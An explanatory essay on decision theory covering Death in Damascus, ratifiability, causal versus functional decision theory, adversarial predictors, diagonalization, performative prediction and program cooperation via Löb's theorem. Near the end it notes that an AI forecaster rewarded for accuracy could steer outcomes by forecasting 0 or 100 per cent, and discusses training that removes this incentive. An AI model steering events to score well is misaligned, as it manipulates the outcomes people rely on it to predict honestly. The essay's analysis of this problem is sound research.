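In 1990, Brian Skyrms modeled how a causal decision theorist might stop switching back and forth between options. In Solomon's description, the man works out the expected utilities, becomes more confident that he will take whichever option looks better, adjusts his beliefs about Death's whereabouts to match, and starts again. He stops when another round would change nothing. In the original story, this happens when he thinks he is equally likely to stay or go, and each city has an expected utility of −5.

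*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017) works through an asymmetric version in which the traveller values her life at $1,000, fleeing to Aleppo costs $1, and Death always predicts correctly. If she starts out 90 per cent sure that she will stay, staying is worth $100 to her and fleeing is worth $899. She therefore grows more confident that she will flee, which makes her think Death is more likely to be in Aleppo, and the difference in value shrinks. The two options are worth the same, $499.50, when she is 50.05 per cent confident that she will stay.

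A higher fare further lowers the probability of fleeing at which the two options balance. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan 2023) sets the fare at a tenth of the value of survival and gives this probability as 47.4 per cent, but its stated payoffs and 99 per cent predictive accuracy yield about 44.9 per cent.

Philosophers who accept this model disagree about what it requires. James Joyce argues that a rational agent must use all free evidence, including evidence about their own leanings, so the man should keep deliberating until he reaches the balance, after which he may pick either city. Frank Arntzenius holds that an ideally rational person would be in balance all along, and that the step-by-step process only shows that a balance exists. Armendt takes Arntzenius to recommend that the man then act on the corresponding mixture, whereas Soares and Levinstein take Arntzenius to be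 telling the man only what to believe.

Armendt thinks CDT needs neither addition. As in the reply to Egan, CDT's advice follows the agent's current beliefs, and a change of advice is an update, like an adviser's after hearing news. If time runs out while the man is deliberating, he should do whatever looks best at that point. Deliberation takes time, and the exact balance can be hard to find in a lopsided problem, so someone who recognizes the pattern can "just pick" without calculating the balance.

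### What stable advice costs

Gallow, in *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability*, objects that a permission is not genuine if it lapses as soon as you use it. One of Gallow's examples also shows that acting on passing beliefs can do more harm than it does in Damascus. You must choose one of three doors. Door X loses you $100, and door P wins you $100. Door Q hides $101 if a predictor expected you to choose X, and nothing otherwise. You are certain that she predicted correctly, and you currently think you will choose X. Under plain CDT, you should take Q, where you will find nothing. A defender can reply that you should not have expected to choose X, since it is worse than P in every case, but then the fault lies in a belief that plain CDT does not forbid.

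Gallow wants a theory whose advice doesn't depend on what you expect yourself to do, and proves that any plausible theory of this kind must violate the Sure Thing Principle. Under this principle, if your choice cannot affect whether an event happens, and two options are equally good supposing it doesn't, you can compare them by supposing that it does. For example, if someone offers you a bet that the world will end tonight, and no money changes hands if it does, you need only consider what happens if it doesn't.

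Gallow's proof starts from a problem as symmetrical as Death in Damascus, in which options A and B tie. Gallow then adds a small chance of a situation in which A is better, which makes A the better option overall by the Sure Thing Principle. By the same principle, adding situations in which A and B have equally good outcomes makes no difference. Gallow uses such additions to rescale the new problem until it matches the original, where A and B tie. So A is both better than B and tied with it, which is a contradiction. The proof assumes that the agent is neutral about risk, and that no one should choose an option whose every outcome is worse than every outcome of the alternatives. Both assumptions are modest, so a critic of CDT who demands stable advice has to give up a principle that CDT satisfies.

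### When Death foresees the coin

Skyrms scores a state of indecision by averaging the options in it. An even balance between the two cities is worth −5, the same as each city, so the man has no reason to leave it. Schwarz, in *Decision problems without equilibria*, a blog post from 2021, argues that this average can be wrong. (The post prints the value as 5, having lost the minus sign.)

Schwarz thinks of indecision as a state of mind that leads to action, as a decision does, except that chance determines which action follows. Suppose Death can foresee which city the undecided man will end up going to. The man is then sure to die, so indecision is worth −10. But he doesn't know where Death is waiting, so as far as he can tell, setting out for Aleppo would give him an even chance of surviving. The same is true of Damascus, so going to either city looks better than staying undecided.

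Schwarz makes the problem more vivid by supposing that Death predicts straight choices with 60 per cent accuracy and the results of indecision with 100 per cent accuracy. The table shows how the man would value each option in each state of mind.

| The man's state of mind | Value of his present course | Value of choosing Aleppo outright | Value of choosing Damascus outright |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled on Aleppo | −6 | −6 | −4 |
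| Settled on Damascus | −6 | −4 | −6 |
| Evenly undecided | −10 | −5 | −5 |

In every row, he would prefer a different option from the one he is taking. The same is true if he leans unevenly between the cities. If he leans 70:30 towards Aleppo, Death is 70 per cent likely to be there, so choosing Damascus outright would be worth −3, against −10 for remaining undecided. He has a 40 per cent chance of survival if he chooses a city outright and none if he remains undecided, but no outright choice is ratifiable.

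A commenter on the post replied that Brouwer's theorem guarantees an equilibrium however we define the options. If we list indecision as a third option, worth −10 wherever Death is, then in equilibrium the man gives it zero probability and gives each city one half. But being evenly divided between the cities is indecision, so the theory would both require and forbid the same state. The commenter concluded that indecision should not count as an option.

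Schwarz agreed that an even balance between the two cities is not an option but maintained that it can still be a solution. A theory that allows it as a solution has to count any penalties attached to it, and the even balance is an equilibrium only if we ignore them. Schwarz seems right about this. Brouwer's theorem can show that there are beliefs under which the two cities look equally good, but not that an agent with those beliefs is in a good position. Nash's proof also needed the assumption that a mixture is worth the average of its outcomes, and that assumption fails for this Death.

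Someone defending the commenter's view could instead say that indecision is only uncertainty about what one will do and involves no chancy process for Death to foresee. Schwarz answers with another story, in which Death's sister watches the man and kills him if he is still uncertain when he finishes deliberating. As before, he would do better to settle on a city, but neither city is ratifiable.

### What to say when nothing is stable

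Schwarz lists four possible verdicts and is unsure which is right. One is that the man faces a rational dilemma, in which everything he could do is forbidden. This preserves the ratifiability requirement and explains why the problem is so uncomfortable, since whichever city he chooses, he will set out believing that the other offered a better chance. But it also makes a straight choice as irrational as indecision, although only a straight choice gives him any chance of survival. And it means he is irrational for breaking a rule that nobody in his position could keep.

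Alternatively, the requirement might apply only to problems that have an equilibrium, and decision theory would give no advice about the rest. Nobody would then be at fault, and since nothing distinguishes the two cities, it's hard to see what advice the theory could have given about them. It is less attractive for the theory to give no advice about indecision, which the man has every reason to avoid. Schwarz also wants decision theory to provide instructions for building an ideal agent, and an engineer cannot build one from instructions that don't cover cases where no option is ratifiable.

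A subtler verdict is that it is indeterminate whether going to Aleppo is permitted or forbidden. Even if the same is true of Damascus, choosing a city outright could be determinately better than indecision. But we need a rule for ranking unstable options to say which comparisons are determinate.

The fourth response is to supply such a rule. Schwarz is tempted by one under which the man should choose either city outright. He will believe that the other city offered a 60 per cent chance of survival, but he knows that he would think the same about this one if he switched. The advice is sensible, but Death has already made the prediction, so choosing firmly is only evidence of a better chance of survival, not a cause of it. Preferring −6 to −10 on that basis looks like the reasoning that CDT rejects in Newcomb's problem, where leaving the $1,000 is evidence of getting a million. A causal decision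 theorist could use such evidence as a last resort when causal reasoning gives no stable answer, but would need to explain why it matters then and not otherwise.

### Dionysos in Damascus

Such a last resort never applies if the problem has an equilibrium, even a dreadful one. In another of Schwarz's examples, the god Dionysos has probably foreseen what you will do, even if you remain undecided. If he expects you in Aleppo or Damascus, he will meet you there and draw you into a mildly unpleasant orgy. If he expects you in Homs, he will release a gas that kills everyone in the other two cities. If you go to Homs, a different god will torture you, whatever Dionysos predicted.

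| | Predicted: Aleppo | Predicted: Damascus | Predicted: Homs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | −1 | 0 | −25 |
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | −1 | −25 |
| Go to Homs | −10 | −10 | −20 |

As before, leaning towards Aleppo or Damascus makes the other look better, and if you are undecided between them, Dionysos foresees which you will end up choosing. Homs is ratifiable, because once you know you are going there, you expect gas in the other cities, and −20 is better than −25. Schwarz thinks this is the only equilibrium but isn't certain. If Dionysos never errs, the three options also look equally bad to someone about 66 per cent inclined towards Homs, but any stronger inclination makes Homs the best option.

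The verdicts of dilemma, silence and indeterminacy don't help here, because they apply only when there is no equilibrium, and going to Homs is one. If you keep the ratifiability requirement, you must go to Homs, a terrible option that nobody would want. The same requirement gave no answer before Homs was added.

Schwarz gives the best defence of going to Homs. You might say that a rational person tries to bring about good outcomes, not to receive good news, and that Dionysos has already arranged the gas because he knew you were rational. You wish he had thought you irrational, but he didn't. People defend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem the same way. But taking both boxes is better whatever the predictor did, whereas going to Homs is better only if Dionysos expected you to go there. If he expected you in either of the other cities, you lose at least nine units by going to Homs.

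To avoid Homs, Schwarz suggests also evaluating coarser options, such as "Aleppo or Damascus". If you know you will go to one of those two and think them equally likely, each is worth −0.5 and Homs is worth −10, so the combined option is ratifiable and far better than Homs. You would then rule out Homs and go to either of the other cities, since no state of indecision between them is stable. The commenter reached the same verdict by asking how much better each choice makes things than its alternatives would have. But if the gas is worth −30 instead of −25, that test favors Homs, because going there improves on the alternatives by 10, while going to Aleppo improves on Homs by only 9. This result is strange, because the values of the torture and the orgy have not changed.

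### The Adversarial Offer

The man in Damascus is in trouble whatever decision theory he follows. Oesterheld and Conitzer constructed a case in which a causal decision theorist could refuse to buy and lose nothing, but instead makes a purchase that loses money on average. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy. Both believe her prediction is 75 per cent likely to be right, and she can foresee any randomizing he is able to do.

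Whichever box he buys has only a 25 per cent chance of containing the $3, so the seller gains an average of $1 − 0.25 × $3 = $0.25. But before choosing, he reasons that she predicted he would buy at most one box, so at least one has money in it. His probabilities for the two boxes being full must therefore add up to at least 1, so he must give one of them at least a 50 per cent chance of being full. He expects to gain at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 from buying that box, so CDT recommends buying it. After paying, he agrees with the seller that the box is probably empty.

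None of his three options is ratifiable. If he knows he will buy one box, the other is at least 75 per cent likely to be full, so buying it would bring an expected profit of at least $1.25. If he knows he will buy nothing, both boxes are probably full.

Oesterheld and Conitzer then turn the average loss into a certain one. On Monday, after making her prediction, the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents. The buyer cannot commit to refusing the boxes, and he expects to buy one and lose 25 cents on average, so he accepts. He could have kept his money by declining both offers.

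The seller can profit even if her predictions are right only 55 per cent of the time, by putting $2.10 in the box instead of $3. A causal decision theorist will still buy, since half of $2.10 is more than $1, and she makes about 5 cents per sale. He could avoid losing money on average by choosing a box with a coin toss she can't foresee. If she has put $3 in one of the boxes, this earns him 50 cents on average. But plain CDT doesn't require him to toss the coin. The seller can also watch him and empty both boxes if he reaches for a coin. He would then lose money by tossing it, so he goes back to buying a box without tossing.

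In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz replies that the argument applies only to a version of CDT that relies on the buyer's beliefs before he deliberates. On Schwarz's version, the buyer should stay undecided. If the seller can't foresee the result, the buyer makes a profit, while an evidentialist buys nothing and earns nothing. If the seller can foresee it, there is no equilibrium, and Schwarz finds it intuitively better to buy nothing.

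The reply doesn't protect everyone who deliberates, though. A buyer who is evenly balanced between the boxes values each at 50 cents and buying nothing at zero. If he follows Armendt's advice to just pick, he will pick a box, and a seller who foresees his pick three times in four will take her 25 cents. In Damascus, just picking did no extra harm because there was no safe option.

### Refusing the gamble

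Solomon defends CDT in a related case by appealing to caution. In the Frustrater, a problem by Jack Spencer and Ian Wells, you can take an envelope containing $40 or one of two closed boxes that hold $100 between them. If the Frustrater predicted that you would take one box, the other holds the full $100. If he predicted the envelope, each box holds $50. At least one box always has an expected value of $50 or more, so CDT never recommends the $40 envelope, even though people who take a box usually find it empty.

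Solomon uses Lara Buchak's theory of risk, in which an agent can give the chance of improving on the worst outcome less weight than its probability. Suppose your weight is the square of the probability, and you think it 50 per cent likely that the Frustrater expected you to take the envelope and 25 per cent likely that he expected each box. Each box is then worth $31.25 to you, less than the envelope. If he is right 90 per cent of the time, you end deliberation about 85 per cent inclined to take the envelope. Causal decision theorists who think such caution irrational can instead reject the intuition that you should take the envelope.

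The same weighting helps less in the Adversarial Offer. A box with an even chance of holding $3 is worth −$1 + 0.25 × $3 = −$0.25 to the cautious buyer, so he declines. But once he expects to decline, each box is at least 75 per cent likely to hold the $3 and is worth at least 69 cents to him, so declining is still not ratifiable. Solomon acknowledges that caution makes no difference in Death in Damascus, where both cities carry the same risk.

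It also doesn't explain why the man should decide by a coin toss that Death can't foresee, though Arif Ahmed thinks it obvious that he should. Solomon suggests that the man may be indifferent between tossing the coin and choosing a city himself, because he already gives each city a 50 per cent chance of being safe. That holds only while he is undecided. Once he has chosen a city, he expects to die there, but if he chooses the coin, he still expects an even chance of surviving.

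### Could anyone foresee an undecided mind?

All of these problems need a predictor who can anticipate someone who keeps changing their mind. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) doubts that such a predictor could exist without technology far beyond today's. Neal's main example is Ahmed's Newcomb insurance problem, in which you take one box or two, then bet on whether a predictor foresaw your choice. If you plan to bet that she was wrong, taking one box pays $75 whatever she predicted, while taking two pays $175 if she predicted one and loses $25 if she predicted two. With a predictor who is right 80 per cent of the time, taking two boxes is worth an average of $135 when you expect to take one, which makes two look better, but only $15 when you expect to take two, which makes one look better.

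Neal imagines forcing a decision with a display that shows "1" or "2" and a button that switches between them. A bell rings when ten minutes remain, and your choice is whatever the display shows when time runs out. During those ten minutes, you keep pressing the button as your beliefs shift. You can't tell exactly when time will run out, so the result is effectively random, even though you never decided to randomize. To predict it, a predictor would have to simulate your thoughts in detail, including stray ideas about dinner and your fidgeting in an uncomfortable chair. Neal concludes that you can't forbid randomizing here without also forbidding the use of CDT, so the problem is useless as a test of CDT.

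Neal leaves open whether the argument extends to the Adversarial Offer. Oesterheld and Conitzer give two reasons to doubt it. First, people are worse at being random than they think. An online program that plays rock-paper-scissors by studying past moves had reportedly won 61 per cent more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds. Those results come from repeated play, and a single agonized choice may be harder to predict, but the seller needs only a small edge. Second, and more decisively, if the buyer is a deterministic program and the seller has its source code, she can run it and see what it will do, however often it changes course along the way. Neal's defence works best for human beings, the participants specified in Neal's version of Newcomb's problem.

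### Choosing the prediction along with the act

Functional decision theory (FDT) removes the instability by changing what the agent treats as fixed. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes a decision as the output of a mathematical function, which a good predictor also computes when modelling the agent. It compares the agent and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe doing the same sum. When an FDT agent imagines choosing differently, she imagines the prediction changing too, to the extent that the prediction is accurate. She therefore never considers going to Aleppo while Death, having modelled her correctly, waits in Damascus.

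This gives an answer in every case above. When fleeing costs $1 and Death never errs, she dies in either city, so she stays and saves the dollar. When Death foresees indecision perfectly, choosing a city outright is worth −6 and indecision −10, so she chooses a city. With an infallible Dionysos, Aleppo and Damascus are worth −1 each and Homs −20, so she avoids Homs. In the Adversarial Offer, buying a box loses 25 cents on average, so she buys nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore see no need for a ratification test.

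Evidential decision theory gives the same answers, but unlike FDT, it takes into account correlations that don't come from a model of the agent's decision. Soares and Levinstein illustrate this with a blackmailer who knows whether your house has a million-dollar termite problem. He predicts your response accurately, and writes to you only if either the house is sound and you will pay him $1,000, or it has termites and you will refuse. An evidentialist who receives the letter pays, because paying is evidence that the house is sound. But paying doesn't affect whether the house has termites, so FDT and CDT both recommend keeping the money.

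In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz objects to FDT's recommendation in a simpler case. Suppose a blackmailer demands $1 to keep a secret that would ruin you, and you will never face such a demand again. FDT recommends refusing, because blackmailers tend to avoid people they expect to refuse. Schwarz thinks refusing is insane, since you are already being blackmailed, but concedes that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises. FDT agents may receive fewer threats, but once threatened, agents who pay do better. To deter blackmail, Schwarz would instead build a CDT agent that cares about other people or has a vengeful streak.

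Another of Schwarz's cases is harder to dismiss. A man knows that having children would make him miserable. He believes his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, and he values existing. So FDT recommends that he have children, even though this would make him miserable and cannot affect his own birth.

FDT also lacks a full definition. To evaluate an option she won't choose, the agent has to suppose that a mathematical function has an output other than its real one. In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from such a false supposition, including both that the predictor filled the box and that the predictor left it empty. Schwarz knows of no good model for supposing the impossible, and asks why the agent couldn't instead suppose that she is the kind of person who chooses the option, which is at least possible.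 Soares and Levinstein acknowledge that a complete version of FDT needs an account of such suppositions and a measure of when two algorithms are similar enough to count as the same.

The second gap matters for realistic predictors. Neal describes a predictor who sorts people into categories, such as philosophy graduate students, and predicts what most people in each category do. This predictor doesn't model anyone's reasoning, so FDT may recommend taking both boxes, which would leave its followers no richer than followers of CDT. Another predictor simulates your thoughts so closely that you can't tell whether you are the simulation. Neal argues that CDT then also recommends taking one box, because your choice might be the one that causes the predictor to fill it. If that is right, FDT has an advantage over CDT only when the predictor's model of you is more detailed than a category but too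 crude to have thoughts of its own, and Neal is unsure whether any such predictors exist.

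## Programs that do the opposite of what is predicted

The seller in the Adversarial Offer could predict a program's choice by running its source code. But if the program has her prediction code, it can run that code, find out which box she expects it to buy, and buy the other one. The seller and the program can't both succeed. The proof adapts an 1891 argument about lists.

### From a list to a program

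Georg Cantor showed that no list, even an infinite one, contains every infinite sequence of two symbols. His method also works on a small table. Each row here is a sequence of heads and tails.

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | **H** | T | T |
| Row 2 | H | **H** | T |
| Row 3 | T | H | **T** |

The diagonal is H, H, T. Swapping every symbol gives T, T, H, which differs from row 1 in the first place, from row 2 in the second and from row 3 in the third. Three rows obviously leave out some of the eight possible sequences, but the same method also works on an infinite list of infinite sequences, and it always produces a sequence that isn't on the list. This general method, called diagonalization, defeats a list, predictor or theory by building something that differs from every entry on the list, or from what the predictor or theory forecasts for it.

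Turing's theorem about halting has the same proof. Suppose a program called Checker could correctly tell, for every program and every input, whether the program would eventually halt. Someone could then write a second program, Swapper, which takes the text of any program and uses Checker to test whether that program halts when given its own text as input. Swapper loops forever if Checker returns "halts" and stops if Checker returns "runs forever". When Swapper is given its own text, it does the opposite of whatever Checker returns, so Checker is wrong about this case and no such program can exist.

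The version for choices is simpler still. A program called Predictor reads another program's source code and returns "left" or "right" as its prediction of what that program will choose. A second program, Contrarian, runs Predictor on Contrarian's own code and chooses the other direction, so Predictor is wrong about it. Programmers have long known how to write programs that print their own code, and a theorem by Stephen Kleene guarantees that a program can always be written to use its own code in this way.

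This contradiction rules out a predictor that always answers in time and is always right about every program able to consult it. Particular programs can still be predicted. Anyone can easily predict Contrarian by running it, because it reverses only Predictor's forecasts. Predictor could also be right about Contrarian if Contrarian couldn't consult it or ran out of time while doing so. The contradiction disappears if a predictor may give no answer or, as with reflective oracles, answer at random.

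The word "diagonalization" also has a looser use. In *Diagonalization*, a LessWrong post from November 2025, the user habryka applies it to a stronger adversary who models everything you will do, including your guesses about him, and picks the action that best exploits it. A commenter pointed out that this reverses the strict sense, in which diagonalization is done to the predictor rather than by it. habryka accepted the narrower meaning as correct but still wanted a word for the broader one.

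### A perfectly rational machine

In *Modeling Rational Players* (1987), the economist Ken Binmore brought this argument into game theory. He thought a rational player should be able to exploit opponents who play badly, instead of assuming that they reason as the player does. He modelled players as Turing machines (idealized computers) that exchange complete descriptions of themselves before the game. A perfectly rational machine would then work out what any opponent would do and make the best reply.

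No program can choose the best response to every opposing program in every game. In matching pennies, Row wins if both players show the same face. Suppose Row's program always names a face and is meant to match whatever Column's program shows. Column can enter a program that runs Row's program on Column's own code and shows the other face. Row's program loses, although a different program could have beaten this opponent by running it and copying the result.

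The assumption that Row's program always names a face affects whether Row has a winning program. Suppose a program that never finishes counts as showing tails. Row can now enter a program that runs Column's program and copies the result. If Column's program tries to run Row's in return, neither finishes, both coins count as tails, and Row wins, so Row's program beats every possible Column. If an unfinished Column counted as heads instead, Column would have the advantage. Whether a perfectly rational machine exists can therefore depend on a rule about unfinished calculations, which descriptions of games usually leave out.

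A machine can also fail to make the best choice when it has no opponent, as in the halting game. The post *A Decision Theory Can Be Rational or Computable, but Not Both* concludes from a similar game that no program can be perfectly rational. That follows only if rationality includes knowing every mathematical fact that affects your payoff. Binmore's argument relies on a weaker assumption, since another program could easily find the fact that Row's program misses.

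### Can a determined person be unpredictable?

The philosopher Michael Scriven made a similar argument about people in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965). He imagined someone choosing between two or more options who cares more about not being predicted than about getting the best option rather than the worst. This person also knows everything the predictor knows about him and can work out what follows from it before he must choose.

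If the predictor's information implied that the agent would turn left, the agent would work this out and turn right, making the implication false. Accurate information therefore implies no prediction about which way the agent will turn. Scriven stressed that this goes beyond the familiar point that announcing a prediction can spoil it. A predictor can avoid that problem by keeping the prediction secret, but secrecy doesn't help here because the predictor can't derive a correct prediction.

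Reversing the forecast to allow for the man's contrariness, a common first response, fails because he can work out the reversal too. He acts against the final forecast, however many reversals came before it. A third person watching both of them might predict him better, as long as he isn't also trying to fool that person. If he has only two options and two predictors disagree, he can't prove both wrong.

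Scriven concluded that even if physical laws fix everything that happens, it doesn't follow that everything is predictable in principle. He did not conclude that choices like the man's lack causes, since an investigator could explain the choice afterwards and a programmer could give a computer the same motive.

In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), David Lewis and Jane Shelby Richardson identified a gap in Scriven's argument. The argument requires a predictor with enough time and computing power to finish the prediction, since otherwise the failure shows only that this predictor had too little of one or the other. It also requires a chooser who can finish reconstructing the prediction. But how much each has to calculate depends on how much the other calculates, and Scriven had assumed without argument that both could finish.

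Suppose a predictor and a chooser each work by running the other's reasoning step by step. A predictor limited to a million steps will fail against a chooser with two million. With three million steps, the predictor can follow the chooser's reasoning to the end, including the point where he runs out of steps and must choose. They can't both succeed, because each would need more steps than the other.

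Lewis and Richardson accept that for any predictor there is some possible chooser whom it can't predict. They deny that this establishes Scriven's claim that there could be a single chooser whom no possible predictor could predict. Giving the chooser unlimited time doesn't help, because if the predictor gets it too, neither may ever finish. Their reply seems right, and it also applies to Contrarian, which defeats the one predictor whose code it contains. In practice, the advantage goes to whoever can model the other and still have time to act.

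### Forecasts that people act against

A public forecast can fail in the same way even if nobody tries to make it fail. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that authoritative economic forecasts would always change the activity they described and so invalidate themselves. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani (in *The Predictability of Social Events*) and Herbert Simon (in a paper on elections) answered that an accurate public forecast can still exist if people's reaction to forecasts has a fixed point.

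Suppose 60 per cent of voters would support a candidate if nobody published a poll. Once a poll appears, some of the leader's supporters don't bother to vote, and others switch to the underdog. In the gradual version, the candidate's share of the vote is 78 per cent minus half the published figure. In the sudden version, she gets 55 per cent unless the forecast puts her above half, in which case 10 per cent of all voters switch from her to her rival.

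| Published forecast | Result if the reaction is gradual | Result if the reaction is sudden |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 58% | 55% |
| 45% | 55.5% | 55% |
| 52% | 52% | 45% |
| 55% | 50.5% | 45% |
| 60% | 48% | 45% |

If the reaction to a forecast is gradual, only a forecast of 52 per cent comes true. If the reaction is sudden, no forecast comes true, because any forecast up to 50 per cent produces a result of 55 per cent and any higher forecast produces 45 per cent.

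The 1954 result requires only that the reaction be continuous. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives a simple version of the proof. The result can't be lower than a forecast of 0 per cent or higher than a forecast of 100 per cent, so if it changes continuously with the forecast, the two must be equal at some forecast. The proof for several quantities at once uses Brouwer's theorem, as Nash's did.

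The sudden version follows Scriven's reply to Simon. Scriven thought a jump at 50 per cent quite plausible, because the predicted winner changes at that point. Even with the jump, a forecast can be accurate if few enough people react. If only three voters in a hundred deserted the candidate, she would get 52 per cent, and a forecast of 52 would be accurate.

Even if voters react continuously to a forecast, an accurate one may be hard to make in practice. If a candidate's support slid from 55 to 45 per cent as the forecast rose from 49.9 to 50.1, a forecast of exactly 50 would come true, but one of 50.1 would miss by about five points. A forecaster also needs to know how people will react, including how many will believe the forecast. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the accurate forecast depends on the degree of belief, which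 forecasters may never discover. Scriven added that Simon's pollster succeeds only by knowing things that the voters don't. A rich, contrary voter could commission the same research and spoil the forecast.

Palacio-Vera shows that forecasters may need less knowledge in some settings. His model contains "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a busy road, and "trackers", who do the same as others, like depositors in a bank run. People revise their expectations after each mistake. With enough hermits, anyone who could make an accurate private forecast can also make an accurate public one, without knowing how widely people will believe it. But this may not hold for the economy as a whole. Jordan (1980) found in *On the predictability of economic events* that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved economies,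 unless it draws on a very narrow class of data.

### Models trained on their own effects

Machine learning researchers began studying the problem in 2020 under the name performative prediction. They replaced the single published number with a model that makes a prediction about each person, and these predictions change the data that developers later collect. A model is performatively stable if it fits the data from its own deployment at least as well as any other model would, so developers who retrain it on that data get the same model back. A model is performatively optimal if it has the smallest average error when each model is tested on the data that its own deployment would produce.

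Retraining often finds a stable model when reactions are weak. In the gradual election, a pollster could publish each poll's result as the next forecast, giving 60, 48, 54, 51, 52.5 and so on, approaching 52. The error halves each time because each extra point in the forecast moves the result by only half a point. If it moved the result by a point and a half, the errors would grow. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner prove a general theorem that requires *εβ*/*γ* to be less than 1. Here *ε* measures how far the data shift when the model changes, *β* how strongly a shift in the data changes the direction training pushes the model, and *γ* how sharply the error rises as the model moves away from the best fit.

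Jumps are common in practice, because people often act only when a prediction crosses a threshold. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, cite evidence from public schools in Wisconsin, where the chance of graduating jumps at the cutoff below which pupils get extra help. In an extreme example they discuss, a school helps every pupil whose predicted chance of graduating is 50 per cent or less, every pupil with help graduates, and every pupil without it fails. If the model predicts 100 per cent, the pupils get no help and fail. The retrained model then predicts 0 per cent, so the next pupils get help and graduate, and the predictions alternate between 0 and 100 per cent forever.

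The optimal prediction in this problem is 50 per cent, which gives a squared error of 0.25. But every pupil graduates when the model predicts 50 per cent, so retraining would move the prediction to 100 per cent. The optimal model is therefore unstable, and no single stable model exists.

Farina and Perdomo proved that a random mixture of models can always be made as close to stable as you like, however people react. In the school example, you could predict 50 per cent for half the pupils, chosen at random, and 51 per cent for the rest. Half of all the pupils then graduate. The mixture has an average squared error of about 0.255, compared with 0.25 for the best single prediction for the resulting data, 50 per cent. Their method mixes the successive models produced by any learning algorithm that, in the long run, does about as well as the best fixed model in hindsight.

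Trying out many models on real people is burdensome, so a follow-up by the same two researchers, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), reduces the number of deployments needed. For a given kind of model, making the permitted error ten times smaller now adds a roughly fixed number of deployments instead of multiplying them.

The school's mixture is stable but nearly useless, because it gives every pupil about the same chance even though the school's decision about help determines each pupil's result. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, found that this problem is general. Forecasters can always produce calibrated predictions, meaning that events given a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time, but these predictions can have the largest possible error. Suppose an event always happens with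 whatever probability the forecast gives it. Every forecast is then calibrated, but a forecast of 50 per cent has an average squared error of 0.25, while forecasts of 0 and 100 per cent have none.

An AI system rewarded for accuracy would therefore have a reason to forecast 0 or 100 per cent in that example, and its forecast would decide whether the event happened. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) suggests training a predictor to treat the outcome as fixed while it adjusts its forecast. The predictor still ends up at a fixed point, but which one depends on accidents such as where training started, not on which would score highest. This training method removes the incentive to steer, although the forecast still influences what happens.

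### No agent does best in every problem

Someone can also build a decision problem around a particular agent, as Contrarian's programmer built a program around a particular predictor. The LessWrong post on logical decision theory (a family of theories that includes FDT) did this with a symmetrical version of the ultimatum game. Two players each demand a whole number of dollars, at least $1. If the demands add up to $10 or less, both players get what they asked for. Otherwise they get nothing.

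Any agent X can play against a rock with "$9" painted on it, which counts as a demand for $9 every time. X either always demands $1 from the rock or sometimes demands something else.

**If X always demands $1**, we can have it play against a copy of itself. The two copies are in the same position, so they earn the same on average. They never share more than $10, so neither averages more than $5. A rock playing in X's place would get $9, because the other X would demand only $1 against a rock.

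If X sometimes demands something other than $1, it averages less than $1 against the rock, because only a demand of $1 earns anything there. A program that always demands $1 would do better.

So for every agent, there is a problem in which another agent does better. This includes the rock, which gets nothing against another rock.

Defenders of logical decision theory reply that the first case isn't a fair problem, meaning one whose payoffs depend on what an agent does or would do and not on how it reaches its decisions. X gives in to a natural rock but not to a reasoning agent that has decided to demand $9, so two players who make the same demand get different amounts. One could just as easily invent a game that pays $100 to anyone who has never followed logical decision theory, and losing that game would prove little.

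The post's author answered that this reply excludes too much. If playing against X is unfair, then X is what makes it unfair, and a theory that is best only when nobody else follows it has a limited claim to be the best. The author proposed counting an agent as allowable only if playing against it is an allowable problem. The two-case proof then applies to every allowable agent, as long as playing against the rock is also allowable.

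A defender can instead change how X responds to the rock. Suppose X accepts a $9 demand with probability slightly below 5/9. Anyone who makes that demand then averages just under $5, so nobody gains by building a rock to exploit X. This is a sensible policy, but it puts X in the second case. Against a natural rock, which nobody built to exploit X, X averages less than 56 cents, while a pushover would earn a dollar.

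One commenter compared the argument to saying it was more rational to buy a particular lottery ticket because that ticket won. The comparison fits if you are choosing an agent without knowing which problems it will face, since the rock's success in one game is a poor reason to prefer rocks. But it doesn't show that some agent does best in every problem. Anyone who calls an agent the best has to first state which problems count, or how likely each one is.

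### Programs that cooperate by proof

Mutual prediction need not lead to conflict. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies programs that read each other's source code before playing the game once. If each program runs the other to see what it does, neither ever finishes. An older solution is a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. No opponent can defect against it while it cooperates, but two such programs will defect against each other if their code differs even slightly.

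FairBot searches instead for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one. If the rules of proof are sound, no opponent can exploit it by defecting while it cooperates. It is less obvious what two FairBots will do, because it seems each might wait for the other to cooperate first.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. Let S be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If a proof of S exists, each FairBot will find a proof that the other cooperates, so both will cooperate and S will be true. This reasoning can be turned into a formal proof of "if S is provable, then S is true". Löb's theorem states that whenever a standard system of arithmetic proves a sentence of that form, it also proves S itself. So a proof of S exists, and both programs find it. The result still holds if the FairBots are written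 in different programming languages, or if they search only proofs up to a sufficiently large length.

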